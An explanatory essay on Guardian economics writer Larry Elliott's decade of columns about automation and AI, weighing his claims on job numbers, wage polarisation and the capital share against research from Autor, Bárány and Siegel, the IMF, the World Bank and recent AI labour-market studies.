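# Larry Elliott on automation, inequality and who gains from new technology

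## What has Larry Elliott argued about machines and jobs, and how has the argument changed?

Larry Elliott (born 1955) is a British journalist who writes about economics for the Guardian. He joined the paper in 1988, was its economics editor from 1996 until November 2024, and has written columns there since. He read history at Cambridge, and his columns about robots are likely to open with steam engines or the spinning jenny. He is on the left and also backed Brexit, a combination that The New European's *The Guardian's chief Brexiteer is stepping down. Good* criticised at length. According to tutor2u's *Larry Elliott bids goodbye at the Guardian* (2024), he argued in his farewell column as editor that the free-market experiment had failed and that no credible alternative had emerged. So he does not assume that a market, left alone, will spread the gains from a new technology.

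Elliott has written about machines and work since at least January 2016. The columns ask three things, often within a few lines of each other:

- **How many jobs will there be?** Automation (using machines or software for tasks that people did before) usually raises productivity, which is output per worker or per hour worked. A country with higher productivity can make the same amount with fewer people, or more with the same people. The arithmetic allows either.
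- **How well will the jobs pay?** The worry here is hollowing out, which economists also call job polarisation: the share of middle-paid jobs falls while the shares of high-paid and low-paid jobs rise. Total employment need not change at all.
- **Who receives the extra income?** The labour share is the part of national income that goes to workers as wages and benefits. The rest, mainly profits and rents, is the capital share.

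Elliott has held much the same view on pay and ownership for ten years. He argues that many of the new jobs will be worse and that the owners of the machines will take most of the gains. His view on how automation will affect the number of jobs has changed a lot.

### The columns, 2016 to 2026

*Fourth Industrial Revolution Brings Promise & Peril for Humanity* (Elliott, 2016), a January column, arose from that year's World Economic Forum in Davos, whose theme was the "fourth industrial revolution", the Forum's name for the present wave of AI, robotics and related technologies. Elliott cited an estimate that automation put 47% of US jobs at risk, and expected smart machines to replace accountants, delivery drivers and estate agents soon. He also repeated a comparison by Klaus Schwab, the Forum's founder, between Detroit's three biggest companies, which employed 1.2 million people in 1990,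 and Silicon Valley's three biggest, which employed 137,000 in 2014 on about the same revenue.

The column does not quite forecast mass unemployment, since it gives no figure for net job losses. It dismisses as fantasy the idea that displaced people will "just walk into another job that pays just as well", which is a claim about pay. Neither Schwab's comparison nor the 47% figure could support a forecast for the whole economy. The comparison covers six companies. The 47% goes back to a 2013 Oxford study, and The Spectator Australia's *The surprising truth about AI and jobs* (2026) describes the method that forecasts since then have shared: split each job into tasks, score which tasks a machine could do, and announce a crisis. That method counts the jobs that machines might affect but leaves out any they might create.

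By the next year Elliott had given an explicit answer in *Robots will not lead to fewer jobs*, published on Sunday 20 August 2017. (The date comes from *Automation will not lead to fewer jobs*, a notice the University of Kent put out because the column drew on work by its economist Christian Siegel.) The second half of the headline is a prediction that the middle class will be hollowed out instead. Elliott distinguished the number of jobs from their quality, and was worried only about the quality.

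In early 2018, Elliott wrote a column headlined *Robots will take our jobs*. The text is milder than the headline, as he still thought a net gain in jobs was possible if society shared out the benefits of the technology. That condition is a real change from August 2017, when he expected the market to find work for people without any help.

Elliott returned to the subject twice within five months of OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The first article, in February 2023, was headlined *The AI industrial revolution puts middle-class workers under threat this time*. *AI will end the west's weak productivity and low growth* (7 April 2023) made the argument more fully. In it, he granted that pessimists had been wrong every time so far, but asked whether AI might destroy more jobs than it creates, or create jobs that pay less than the old ones. He thought this time might well be different,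 though "nobody knows for sure" how many jobs AI will affect. He was firmer about pay, because of which tasks are hard for machines, and about timing. He expected no immediate transformation, because companies had invested heavily in their existing systems and "machines are expensive and workers cheap".

The most pessimistic column is *AI is destroying jobs – and the energy crisis could make that much worse* (16 April 2026). Elliott begins with creative destruction, the idea that capitalism renews itself by scrapping outdated technologies, and then argues that the potential for disruption is greater now that machines are "able to both think and learn". According to the *Larry Elliott* page on journalist.net, which summarises his recent columns, he warned of large-scale job losses, particularly in white-collar work. The page also notes that war in the Middle East had pushed up energy prices,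 the IMF was warning of recession, and firms short of money were turning to AI to cut costs. So part of the unemployment Elliott feared was the kind that any bad recession brings.

### Two arguments about customers

Elliott took the 2017 argument against mass unemployment from Kallum Pickering, an economist at the bank Berenberg. It goes like this:

1. A firm replaces people with machines only if it expects to make more profit by doing so.
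2. Profit requires sales, and sales require customers with money.
3. If machines put everybody out of work, there would be no customers, and so no profit in having bought the machines. Firms therefore can't automate their way to mass unemployment.
4. People's wants don't run out, whereas labour is scarce. Displaced workers can always find something else to make or do that somebody will pay for.

The problem with step 3 is that it is true of firms as a group, but each firm decides only for itself. A supermarket that sacks a hundred cashiers saves all their wages and loses only what they spent in its shops, which is very little. If every employer reasons this way, the customers can disappear even though nobody chose that outcome.

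The 2026 argument addresses that gap. It comes from *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence*, which the investment research firm CitriniResearch published in February 2026. The piece is written as a memo from June 2028 and labelled "a scenario, not a prediction". In the scenario, AI improves, and companies lay off white-collar staff and put the savings into more AI, which makes further layoffs possible. People who lost their jobs spend less, as do people who think they might be next. Companies that sell to consumers then see revenue fall, and they protect their margins in the way that has worked so far, by cutting staff and buying AI. The memo calls each company's response "rational" and the collective result "catastrophic".

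CitriniResearch starts with white-collar workers because, on its figures, they hold half of US jobs and account for about 75% of discretionary consumer spending. A 2% fall in white-collar employment therefore cuts discretionary spending by about 3–4%. In the scenario, by June 2028 US unemployment is 10.2% and share prices have fallen 38% from their peak.

### Where the wages go

Both arguments turn on what happens to the money that firms stop paying in wages. CitriniResearch gives an example with numbers. A company used to spend $100 million a year on employees and $5 million on AI; now it spends $70 million and $20 million. Payroll is down by $30 million and the AI budget is up by $15 million, which leaves another $15 million for the shareholders, or for the customers if the company cuts its prices. (The scenario elsewhere has every dollar saved on staff flowing into AI. In its own example,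 half does.)

None of the $30 million has vanished. It has become the income of shareholders, chipmakers, data-centre builders and electricity companies. Write *W* for the wages cut, *a* for the fraction that the workers used to spend, and *b* for the fraction that the new recipients spend or invest. Then, before any knock-on effects,

fall in total spending = *W* × (*a* − *b*).

Suppose, for illustration, that workers spent 95 cents of each dollar and the new recipients spend or invest 60 cents. Total spending then drops by $10.5 million. If the recipients also spend or invest 95 cents, it doesn't drop. Pickering's argument depends on *b* being about as large as *a*, while the Citrini spiral requires *b* to stay well below *a* for years without anyone else making up the difference.

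The trading firm Citadel Securities attacked the scenario on this point within days. Its *The 2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* accepts that owners spend less of each extra dollar than workers do, but replies that they still spend some of it. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, reports a stronger version, in which the scenario works only if wages collapse completely and owners spend nothing. That version overstates what the scenario requires, because spending falls whenever *b* is smaller than *a*, and *b* = 0 is only the worst case.

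An October 2016 post on Bank Underground, the Bank of England's staff blog, is a better test of the disagreement. In it, the Bank economist John Lewis took up the same worry, asking who will buy all those driverless taxi rides if robots impoverish the workers. Lewis answered that the robots' owners must do something with their income. They can spend it or invest it. If they save it, the financial system can lend the savings to somebody else who wants to invest. If people want to save more than firms want to invest, the central bank can "usually" cut interest rates until the two match.

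The word "usually" matters a lot here. One reader objected at the time that interest rates had been falling for decades, and asked what happens if the rate needed to restore full employment is far below zero. That was a strong objection in 2016, when rates were close to zero already. It was weaker in 2026, when there was more room to cut. But an energy shock pushes prices up, and central banks are reluctant to cut rates while prices are rising. This makes Elliott's pairing of AI with the energy crisis more than a journalist's hook: the shock ties up the very tool that Lewis was relying on. (Another of Elliott's April 2026 columns called for interest rate cuts.)

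Even if owners do spend, their spending may not employ anyone. Lewis used a parable about fishermen to explain how better technology can raise wages. When firms get better nets, each fisherman catches more, so an extra fisherman is worth more to the firm and wages go up. This works because a net is useless without somebody to cast it. Lewis conceded that wages might not rise if machines came to replace human thinking, the one input that only people had been able to supply. Labour might then be displaced, as horses were in the early 20th century. He thought this plausible in theory but a long way off.

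In CitriniResearch's scenario, it has happened. Both sides discuss the cash machine. According to Lewis, the number of US bank tellers doubled between 1970 and 2010 because cash machines made branches cheaper to run and the banks opened more of them. CitriniResearch accepts this history but answers that every new job of that sort "required a human to perform it", whereas AI keeps improving at the very tasks that displaced people would move into. If that is right, owners could spend all their income and still hire few people, because the money would go on chips, electricity and more AI. Elliott's 2017 and 2026 arguments therefore differ in their assumption about *b*, with a condition attached, namely whether the owners spend or invest their gains *on things that people are needed to make*. His remark about machines that think and learn suggests that he sees it that way too.

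Citadel responds to this part by arguing that computing power is limited. Replacing office workers on a large scale would need vastly more of it than firms use now, so its price would rise, and firms would stop replacing people wherever a machine cost more than a person. That limit certainly exists, but prices may have to rise a long way to reach it. In the scenario, a $200-a-month AI agent does the work of a product manager paid $180,000 a year. At those invented prices, the agent's cost could rise 75-fold before the manager became cheaper. Citadel makes a stronger case when it points to physical, supervisory and relational work that software handles badly, and to the construction workers whom the data-centre boom is already employing.

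### What the employment data show so far

The evidence up to November 2026 fits the 2017 column better than the 2026 one, at least on the number of jobs. The best support for the pessimists comes from a US study by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford, who used records from ADP, a large payroll company. In the first version, from August 2025, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 13% relative to less exposed work. The Australian economist and politician Andrew Leigh, surveying this literature in November 2026, treats the result as a hint of a hiring slowdown. *AI Lets Novices Catch Up While the Biggest Gains Flow to Capital* (Leigh 2026) also cites research that attributes most of the US slowdown to working from home, which makes new recruits harder to train and supervise. The two explanations are hard to separate, because a job done entirely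 on a computer is both easy to do from home and likely to be exposed to AI.

Danish data avoid some of this because they show which employers use the technology. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces, in 11 exposed occupations, and linked the answers to official employment records. Their first results, in 2025, ruled out average effects on earnings or hours larger than 1%. Early-career employment in exposed occupations did fall in Denmark, but Leigh reports that the firms that adopted chatbots were not driving the fall. That is hard to reconcile with AI being the main cause. However, the surveys date from 2023 and 2024, before the jump in coding agents in late 2025 with which the Citrini story begins, so they provide evidence about chatbots but little about agents.

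Leigh notes that a report by Australia's federal employment department found that entry-level outcomes had mostly held up. The Australian layoffs that made headlines in autumn 2026 are weaker evidence of AI job losses than they seem. Quiggin (2026), in *Is the AI job apocalypse finally here?*, points out that National Australia Bank denied that AI played any part in its cuts, and that the bank has announced mass sackings in most years since 2010 while its total headcount stayed the same. Qantas cited AI when it cut 850 jobs, but it was sending the work to India.

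Two other figures support the same conclusion, but only weakly. US job postings for software engineers were up 11% on the year in early 2026, according to the Indeed data that Citadel used, but postings count vacancies rather than hires. A European Central Bank study of 5,000 eurozone firms found that those adopting AI were 4% more likely to hire, according to The Spectator Australia. Growing firms tend to buy software and take on staff at the same time, so this doesn't show that AI caused the hiring.

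Britain is the hardest case for an optimist. Curtice (2026), in *Jobs-pocalypse or productivi-splosion?*, written for the Resolution Foundation think tank, noted "worrying upticks in youth unemployment" in February, and by June more than a million young people were not in education, employment or training. British productivity was also rising, as one would expect if machines were replacing people. But Richard Partington's Guardian article, *Labour can learn from history as tech hits jobs*, traces much of the productivity gain to falling employment in low-paid sectors, above all retail, where employers blamed higher national insurance contributions and the rising living wage. CitriniResearch, and Elliott in April, had expected AI to affect other kinds of work before shop work. Elliott's own column on youth joblessness, in June 2026, emphasised weak demand for labour, the cost of hiring, poor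 employment support and worsening mental health, and journalist.net's summary of it does not mention AI.

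## Why might the new jobs pay less than the old ones?

Elliott's argument about pay starts from Moravec's paradox. In the 1980s AI researchers noticed that computers were good at things people find hard, like algebra and draughts, but very bad at things a toddler can do, like spotting a cup and picking it up. The roboticist Hans Moravec argued that animals have had hundreds of millions of years to evolve the ability to see and move, so people do both without noticing the difficulty, while abstract reasoning evolved recently and is still rather shaky. In his August 2017 column, Elliott gave the example that you would choose a computer to beat Magnus Carlsen, then the world chess champion, but a person to clean the pieces afterwards.

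Wages depend on how many other people could do the work, so cleaning chess pieces pays badly no matter how hard it is to build a robot for the job. The MIT economist David Autor (2024) illustrates this in *AI Could Actually Help Rebuild The Middle Class* with two jobs that both consist of preventing collisions. In 2022, median pay in the US was $132,250 for air traffic controllers and $33,380 for crossing guards. Most controllers could fill in for a crossing guard, but not the other way round. So if machines take over the reasoning, the seeing and moving left to people is often work that almost anyone can do.

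### A three-person economy

Elliott took the next step in his argument from Dhaval Joshi, a strategist at the investment research firm BCA Research. Joshi imagined an economy with three workers: an innovator at the top, a manufacturer in the middle, and someone who tends animals at the bottom. The innovator invents a machine, and its effect on pay depends on whose job it can do. The wages in this table are invented.

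| | Innovator | Manufacturer | Animal tender | Lower two together | People in work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the machine | 100 | 50 | 20 | 70 | 3 |
| Machine tends the animals, and the tender retrains as a manufacturer | 100 | 50 | 50 | 100 | 3 |
| Machine does the manufacturing, and the manufacturer becomes a tender | 100 | 20 | 20 | 40 | 3 |

Unemployment figures alone would not distinguish the rows. Moravec's paradox is the reason to expect the outcome in the bottom row, since tending animals takes perception and movement, which are hard to automate.

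Both machines make the economy richer. Suppose that each wage equals the value of what the worker makes, and that prices don't change. Output rises from 170 to 220 if the machine tends the animals, and from 170 to 190 if it does the manufacturing. But in the manufacturing case, total wages fall from 170 to 140, and the machine's owner gets the remaining 50 of output.

The model leaves out a good deal, including the cost of retraining. This makes the middle row look too favorable, because a tender who could become a manufacturer for free would presumably have done so already. The bottom row doesn't have this problem, since moving down is easier. The model also keeps wages fixed when the number of people competing for a job doubles. Two tenders where there used to be one might each earn less than 20, and two manufacturers might each earn less than 50.

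The biggest omission from Joshi's economy is new work in the middle of the pay range, such as repairing the machine. Autor points out that there was no demand for electricians until people had uses for electricity, and such jobs paid decently because they needed training that few people had.

A month after the column, Caselli and Manning (2017), two economists at the London School of Economics, complained that claims of general harm to workers rested largely on verbal arguments. *Robot Arithmetic* uses formal models instead and finds that, under plausible assumptions, new technology raises the average wage. One condition is that investment goods, such as machines, get cheaper relative to consumer goods, as they have done. In Joshi's economy nothing gets cheaper, and the owner keeps the whole saving. Caselli and Manning also accept that technology can shift relative wages a lot, so the manufacturer's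 own pay can fall even if the average rises.

### Polarisation that began before computers

Elliott thought the prediction in the bottom row was already coming true. In the United States, bars and restaurants had been adding a lot of jobs. Employers normally raise wages when they can't find staff, but in Britain, where unemployment was down to 4.4%, pay was rising by only 2.1% a year, less than inflation. He suggested that technology might be "hollowing out the middle class" and that the new jobs might be worse than the old ones. A reply in the conservative magazine National Review questioned his forecast of more jobs but described him as "on stronger ground" on this point.

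This evidence is suggestive at best. A boom in restaurant jobs could mean that people are eating out more, and it doesn't show whether the waiters used to be bookkeepers. Weak pay could also have other causes. The Economic Policy Institute, a left-leaning US think tank that might have been expected to take Elliott's side, argued in 2017 that policy decisions on globalisation, collective bargaining, labour standards and unemployment had held wages down. It called the attention to robots a distraction.

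Elliott also cited Christian Siegel, the Kent economist, and this research sits awkwardly with the rest of the column. Bárány and Siegel (2017), in *Job Polarization and Structural Change*, used US data from 1950 to 2007. They found that middle-wage workers had been losing ground since the 1950s, in both employment and wage growth. (Elliott wrote of advanced countries in general, but the data are American.) Their explanation goes like this:

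1. Output per worker grows faster in manufacturing than in services.
2. People don't respond by buying goods alone. They also want haircuts and banking, so factories need fewer workers while services, both low-end and high-end, need more.
3. To attract those workers, service employers have to raise wages relative to manufacturing.
4. Factory jobs tend to be in the middle of the wage distribution, so the middle shrinks and its pay lags.

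Depending on the assumptions, this model predicts 62% to 99% of the change in employment shares and 33% to 59% of the rise in service wages relative to manufacturing wages.

Technology is still part of the explanation, because machines are one reason factories became more productive, and Bárány and Siegel allow that mechanisation before the computer may have played a role. But Moravec's paradox isn't, because computers' skill at logic can't have started a process that was under way decades before computers reached most workplaces.

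Step 3 also slightly weakens Joshi's arithmetic. If services have to raise wages to attract people, the tender's 20 should rise towards the manufacturer's 50. A machinist who becomes a waiter still takes a pay cut, but a smaller one than if wages were fixed.

### What replaced Britain's middling jobs

Britain lost many middle-paid jobs, but better-paid ones mostly took their place. Salvatori (2018), in *The anatomy of job polarisation in the UK*, ranked occupations by their pay in 1979, divided them into tenths by employment, and tracked each tenth's share of jobs until 2012. The share in middle-paid occupations (the third to eighth tenths) fell by 19 percentage points, while the top two tenths gained 16 points and the bottom two gained 3.

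*Don’t blame the robots*, a plain-language summary of the research from the University of Essex's Institute for Social and Economic Research, reports that in America, by contrast, job growth at the bottom of the labour market gradually overtook growth at the top, and in the 2000s the new jobs were mainly low-skilled. Elliott's example of work in bars and restaurants therefore fits America better than Britain.

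The Resolution Foundation's *Looking through the hourglass* (Gardiner and Corlett, 2015) found much the same for 1993 to 2014, counting hours worked instead of jobs. The change in each tenth's share formed a "lopsided" U-shape, with far more growth at the top. The share of low-skilled work fell in the late 1990s and early 2000s, and was roughly flat afterwards. During the financial crisis the pattern moved back towards Elliott's picture for a while, with a sharper fall in the middle and slight growth at the bottom. He may have been generalising from those years.

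Whether employment has polarised depends on how you rank jobs. In *The Polarization Myth*, Oesch and Piccitto (2019) found that British employment polarised between 1992 and 2015 if you rank occupations by earnings, but shifted towards higher-ranked occupations if you rank them by education, prestige or job satisfaction. Earnings are the right ranking for an argument about pay, so this doesn't refute Elliott, but it does suggest that some of the growing low-paid jobs weren't bad in other respects.

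To judge how much of the change was due to technology, Gardiner and Corlett scored occupations by how routine their tasks were and by how easily an employer could move them abroad. The routine score predicted the decline far better than the offshoring score. Machine operatives and secretaries declined most, as one would expect if computers had caused the decline.

Salvatori is more sceptical and emphasises the supply of workers instead. Employers who can hire plenty of graduates create more graduate jobs. The share of graduates among British employees tripled, and ISER attributes all of the growth in top occupations and a third of the decline in middling ones to better-educated workers.

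Salvatori's other reason for doubt is that clerks' pay has kept growing. ISER reports that since the 1990s it has grown at about the same rate as pay in professions such as law and medicine, where real wages rose by about 64%. If machines were reducing the demand for clerks, their pay should have suffered along with their numbers. One explanation is that computers took over the filing and the remaining secretaries took on organising work that managers used to do. I find that believable, but it would mean that average pay rose partly because the most routine posts disappeared, so the rise would have done little for the people who had held them.

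None of these figures follow individuals, which matters for Elliott's claim because the 1979 and 2012 workforces were largely different people. If a typist lost her job in 1985 and became a shop assistant while her daughter became a solicitor, the statistics could show a middling job replaced by a top one. Gardiner and Corlett ask what happens to displaced workers but don't answer. So the British evidence counts against the idea that the new jobs are mostly bad, but it doesn't show whether the people who lost the old jobs got the good ones.

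### The forecast of weak pay and low interest rates

In 2017 Elliott expected weak wage growth and low interest rates to last. If most new jobs pay badly, low unemployment won't push up wages and prices, so the central bank has no reason to raise rates.

It didn't turn out that way. Office for National Statistics figures show regular pay in early 2024 growing by 5.8% a year in the private sector and 6.4% in the public sector. Late 2024 is a good comparison because unemployment was back at 4.4%, the rate in Elliott's column. Pay was then growing by 5.6%, according to the news report *UK pay growth rises despite firms cutting jobs after budget*, compared with 2.1% in 2017. The Bank of England's main interest rate, 0.25% when he wrote, reached 5.25% in August 2023.

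Pay growth has since slowed, to below 4% by January 2026, and EconoTimes' *UK Unemployment Falls to 4.6% as Pay Growth Slows in July-September* (2026) describes a further slowdown in the autumn. Young (2026) reports in *Wage growth slows to 3.5 per cent as unemployment falls again* that the rate was 3.5%, still well above the 2017 figure. Traders were betting on an interest-rate rise in December.

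Elliott looks closer to right once we adjust for inflation. Workplace Journal's *UK wage growth slows as real pay remains modest, ONS data shows* (2026) reports that real regular pay rose by a weak 0.4% or 0.5% in the year to January 2026, depending on the price index. But the forecast was also that cheap labour would keep inflation and interest rates down, and that part failed. Weak real pay after a burst of inflation is also poor evidence about the effect of robots, because prices can rise faster than wages with or without automation.

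### Does generative AI fit the pattern?

Moravec's paradox doesn't by itself explain why middle earners should suffer more than high earners, since lawyers and engineers also reason for a living. Autor's explanation is that conventional computers can only follow explicit rules. Bookkeeping, typing and assembly work consist largely of following rules, and they used to pay middling wages. Choosing a cancer treatment and cleaning a hotel room both depend on know-how that nobody can fully write down, so computers could do neither. Generative AI learns from examples and can pick up some of that know-how, so professionals have lost part of their protection from automation.

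Elliott drew this conclusion in 2023, when he wrote that white-collar jobs were now most at risk. In Joshi's economy, the innovator would be the one replaced. If the innovator takes a second manufacturing job, wages go from 100, 50 and 20 to 50, 50 and 20, which makes them more equal but lowers the total by 50. The displaced worker still ends up in a worse job, as Elliott has always argued, but the middle of the wage range gains a worker instead of losing one.

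Joshi has also argued the opposite. *Why Robots Will NOT Kill Middle Incomes* predicts that AI will make jobs that rely on IQ obsolete, including many graduate jobs, while people with high emotional intelligence will be in demand to work alongside it, often on middle incomes. But plenty of jobs already need emotional skill and pay badly. Autor says childcare is among the lowest-paid jobs because employers require little training or certification.

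AI may instead help less-skilled workers do better-paid work. The best-known evidence comes from Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who studied 5,172 customer-support agents as their employer introduced an AI assistant. With the assistant, agents resolved 15% more problems an hour on average. Novices and less-skilled agents improved by 30–34%, while the most experienced hardly improved. Leigh notes that agents with two months' experience who used the assistant did about as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't.

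Those agents all had the same job, so the study can't show whether AI narrows the gap between people with different amounts of education. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) tested that in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* They asked 1,174 adults in Argentina to read several sources of information about a business problem and write a reply to their boss. Some participants, chosen at random, had an AI assistant that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The better-educated group scored 0.548 standard deviations higher than the less-educated group without the assistant, but only 0.139 higher with it, about a quarter of the original gap. Both groups improved, the less-educated by 1.242 standard deviations and the better-educated by 0.834.

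Then the researchers took the assistant away and asked follow-up questions. Less-educated people who had used it did slightly better than those who hadn't, by 0.171 standard deviations, so they hadn't just copied its answers. But much of the education gap came back. The people who did well on these questions had used the AI heavily and also worked hard at the task themselves.

Other studies suggest the opposite. Cruces and colleagues cite a study of more than 160,000 software developers in which experienced developers gained the most, and a trial among Kenyan entrepreneurs in which AI advice helped stronger businesses and hurt weaker ones. An AI assistant does less to narrow the gap between stronger and weaker users when they have to judge which of its suggestions are good.

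Even where novices do catch up, higher productivity needn't mean higher pay. In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) give a hypothetical example in which an AI tool lets "any kid with a screwdriver" maintain an aircraft. Aircraft mechanics in the United States had median pay of $79,000 in 2024. With the tool, airlines would still need people to turn the screws, but those people would need no special training and there would be many more of them to choose from, so the reason for paying them well would be gone. This is the bottom row of Joshi's table without anybody changing employer.

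If a tool suggests tests and repairs to a trained mechanic and helps the mechanic practise on difficult cases, training still matters, and a good mechanic can do more. Acemoglu and colleagues distinguish technologies that level expertise from those that create new tasks requiring new expertise, and regard only the second kind as clearly good for workers. They think AI could create many more such tasks, but that companies will invest too little in this use of it, because firms see more profit in automation and AI developers treat replacing human abilities as the goal.

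Autor's earlier essay also sets the condition that workers have "foundational training", since a nail gun saves a roofer time but is dangerous for a hobbyist. The essay explicitly describes what is attainable, not what it predicts will happen. The economist Joshua Gans, in *WTF is pro worker AI*, objects that the category is too vague and doubts that anyone knows what pro-worker AI is. His complaint is fair because both tools help a worker do more, and telling them apart requires guessing who else could then do the job.

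Danish employment records come closer than productivity experiments to settling what happens to pay. They showed almost no average effect of chatbots on earnings, which is evidence against both a rapid fall in white-collar pay and a rapid rise in pay for the less skilled.

The other half of Elliott's argument, that machines won't take over physical jobs, is also less secure than it was in 2017. Acemoglu and colleagues still consider the core tasks of craft and health-care workers unsuited to full automation "at least at present", partly because they take dexterity. But they include driving among the work that AI seems likely to automate, and driving is mostly perception and movement. If robots also get good at physical work such as cleaning, displaced office workers will have fewer low-paid jobs to fall back on, and the main concern will again be the number of jobs, as in Elliott's 2026 question,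 rather than pay.

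## Do the owners of the machines take most of the gains?

Elliott has made this claim in a weaker and a stronger form. In January 2016, in *Fourth Industrial Revolution Brings Promise & Peril for Humanity*, he expected the benefits of smart machines to go to "a relatively small elite". The stronger form is in the headline of his October 2018 column, *Don't believe the World Bank – robots will steal our wages*. If a robot steals your wages, you have less than before, whereas in the 2016 version you might be slightly better off while somebody else gets very rich. The difference matters more if the headline of his April 2023 column is right and AI ends the west's weak productivity and low growth, because there would be a lot of extra income to divide.

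### A smaller share of a larger income

The labour share is total pay divided by total output. Dividing both by the number of workers gives a more useful version:

labour share = average pay ÷ output per worker.

(*The Best of Times, the Worst of Times*, a note on the economics of robots, has the same formula as *s* = *wL*/*Y*, with *w* for the real wage, *L* for labour and *Y* for output.)

The labour share, the portion of output that goes to workers, falls whenever pay grows more slowly than output per worker, even if pay is growing. Suppose an economy has an output of 100, of which workers get 60 and owners get 40. If output per worker rises by 20% and pay by 5%, with the same number of workers, output becomes 120 and total pay becomes 63. The labour share drops from 60% to 52.5%, although the average worker has 5% more. The owners' income rises from 40 to 57, so they get 17 of the extra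 20, or 85% of the gain.

Elliott's claim is about who gets the gain, and a falling labour share doesn't settle that by itself. The workers' part of the gain is

starting labour share × growth in pay ÷ growth in output per worker.

If workers' share of income starts at 60%, owners get more than half of the gain only when pay grows less than five-sixths as fast as output per worker. Worldwide, pay has grown faster than that. UN News' *Tech progress, automation, AI, cut workers' share of wealth* (2024) quotes an International Labour Organization (ILO) official who said labour income rose 53%, five percentage points less than productivity. At those rates, a 60% share would fall to about 58%, but workers would still receive 55% of the gain.

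### Detroit in 1990 and Silicon Valley in 2014

Elliott's main evidence in 2016 was Klaus Schwab's comparison of the three biggest companies in each place. The last two rows of this table follow from the first three.

| | Detroit, 1990 | Silicon Valley, 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $250bn | $247bn |
| Market value | $36bn | $1.09tn |
| Employees | 1.2 million | 137,000 |
| Revenue per employee | $208,000 | $1.8m |
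| Market value per employee | $30,000 | $8m |

Elliott attributed the gap to marginal cost, the cost of supplying one more unit. A carmaker must buy steel and pay workers for every extra car. A company with a successful app spends almost nothing to serve one more user, so nearly all of the extra revenue is profit. It also needs less capital to get started and has no physical product to store or transport.

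Market value per employee was about 265 times as high in Silicon Valley. Employing fewer people per dollar of sales accounts for a factor of almost 9. The remaining factor of about 31 comes from the stock market, where investors paid $4.41 for each dollar of annual sales in 2014, compared with 14 cents in 1990. Investors pay for profits they expect in future, so most of the difference is in wealth that owners hoped to turn into income later.

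Adjusting for inflation also narrows the gap in revenue per employee, from almost ninefold to about fivefold. US consumer prices rose by about 80% between 1990 and 2014, so Detroit's sales were worth roughly $450bn in 2014 money. The comparison leaves out workers at suppliers and contractors. If a company designs phones and pays another firm to assemble them, the assembly workers don't count as its employees.

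Workers and owners divide only a firm's value added, which is its revenue minus what it buys from other firms. Schwab's figures include neither value added nor wages, so we can't calculate the labour share in either place from them. They do show that a company could become enormously valuable without hiring many people.

The World Bank's *World Development Report 2019* makes a similar comparison, with a similar flaw. IKEA took more than seventy years to reach annual sales of $42bn, while the Chinese company Alibaba reached $700bn in 15 years. But the $700bn is the value of everything sold through Alibaba's site, by more than nine million merchants who don't work for Alibaba.

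### The World Bank and the trade unions

The Bank's report, public by October 2018, was mostly reassuring. The Bank called the threat to jobs from technology "exaggerated". Rich countries had lost industrial jobs, but East Asia had gained more than they lost; in Vietnam, industry's share of employment rose from 9% in 1991 to 25% in 2017. The Bank also thought social media had led people to believe inequality was rising when often it wasn't. In 37 of 41 emerging economies, the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of how unequally households share income, fell or didn't change between 2007 and 2015.

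On 12 October the International Trade Union Confederation (ITUC) published a hostile reply with the same main title as the Bank's report, *World Development Report 2019*. The unions objected that the Bank had counted a rise of up to one percentage point as "unchanged", and that it had begun its comparison at the start of a financial crisis, when rich people often take large losses. The Bank highlighted Russia, where the top tenth's share of income fell from 52% to 46% between 2008 and 2015. Over the same years the real price of oil, the source of many Russian fortunes, fell by 58%.

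These are good objections, and a simpler one is that the Bank used data from emerging economies to answer a worry held by people in advanced ones. The Gini coefficient is also the wrong measure for Elliott's claim, because it can stay flat while the labour share falls, for example if low wages catch up with high wages at the same time. According to the ITUC, the Bank acknowledged in its own chapter on firms that the labour share had fallen in most economies over 37 years. If so, the Bank had conceded the weaker form of Elliott's claim.

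The ILO also criticised the report, but the remarks quoted by the Bretton Woods Project (2018), a group that monitors the Bank, are mainly about labour regulation and social protection.

### The IMF's robot economy

The unions also cited a working paper from the International Monetary Fund. *Should We Fear the Robot Revolution? (The Correct Answer is Yes)* (Berg, Buffie and Zanna, 2018) uses a model with two kinds of capital. Robots, which here include computers and AI, do the same work as people. Traditional capital, such as buildings, becomes more productive when there is more labour to use it, whether human or robotic. The model also has workers, who spend everything they earn, and capitalists, who save and invest. Wages adjust until everybody has a job, so robots can hurt workers only by lowering their pay.

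When robots improve, they add to the supply of labour, and wages fall. Profits rise, and capitalists invest more, at first mainly in robots. Later they also build up traditional capital, which needs people as well as robots, so demand for human workers recovers and wages eventually pass their old level.

Whether wages fall at the start depends on the condition

*σ*₂ > *σ*₁ ÷ *θ*.

Here *σ*₂ measures how easily firms can swap robots for people. A value of 2.5 means when robots become 1% cheaper relative to people, firms raise the ratio of robots to people by 2.5%. *σ*₁ measures how easily firms can swap traditional capital for labour, whether done by people or robots, and *θ* is traditional capital's share of costs. Berg and colleagues set *σ*₁ at 0.5 and *θ* at 0.35, so wages fall if *σ*₂ is above about 1.4.

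In their first simulation *σ*₂ is 2.5 and robots become three times as productive, with most of the improvement coming in the first fifteen years. Pay stays below its starting level for twenty years. In the long run output is 71% higher and pay is 24% higher, and the labour share falls from 61% to 44%. (The formula above gives the same share: 61 × 1.24 ÷ 1.71 is about 44.) Owners end up with about 79% of the gain, although they must spend some of it replacing worn-out machines.

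The model supports both forms of Elliott's claim. In the model, robots reduce people's wages for twenty years, and then workers gain while owners gain far more. The ITUC quoted the finding on the labour share but left out the eventual rise in pay. The twenty-year wait is shorter than Engels' pause, the decades of early British industrialisation when, as National Review noted, real wages stagnated while the profit rate doubled.

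Other versions of the model are worse for workers. If robots are perfect substitutes for people, pay falls permanently by 13.4% and the labour share falls towards zero. If robots replace only low-skilled workers, those workers' pay falls by 26–56% in the long run, while skilled workers earn 56–157% more. Even when robots can do only some tasks, pay stays low for 27 years in the base case.

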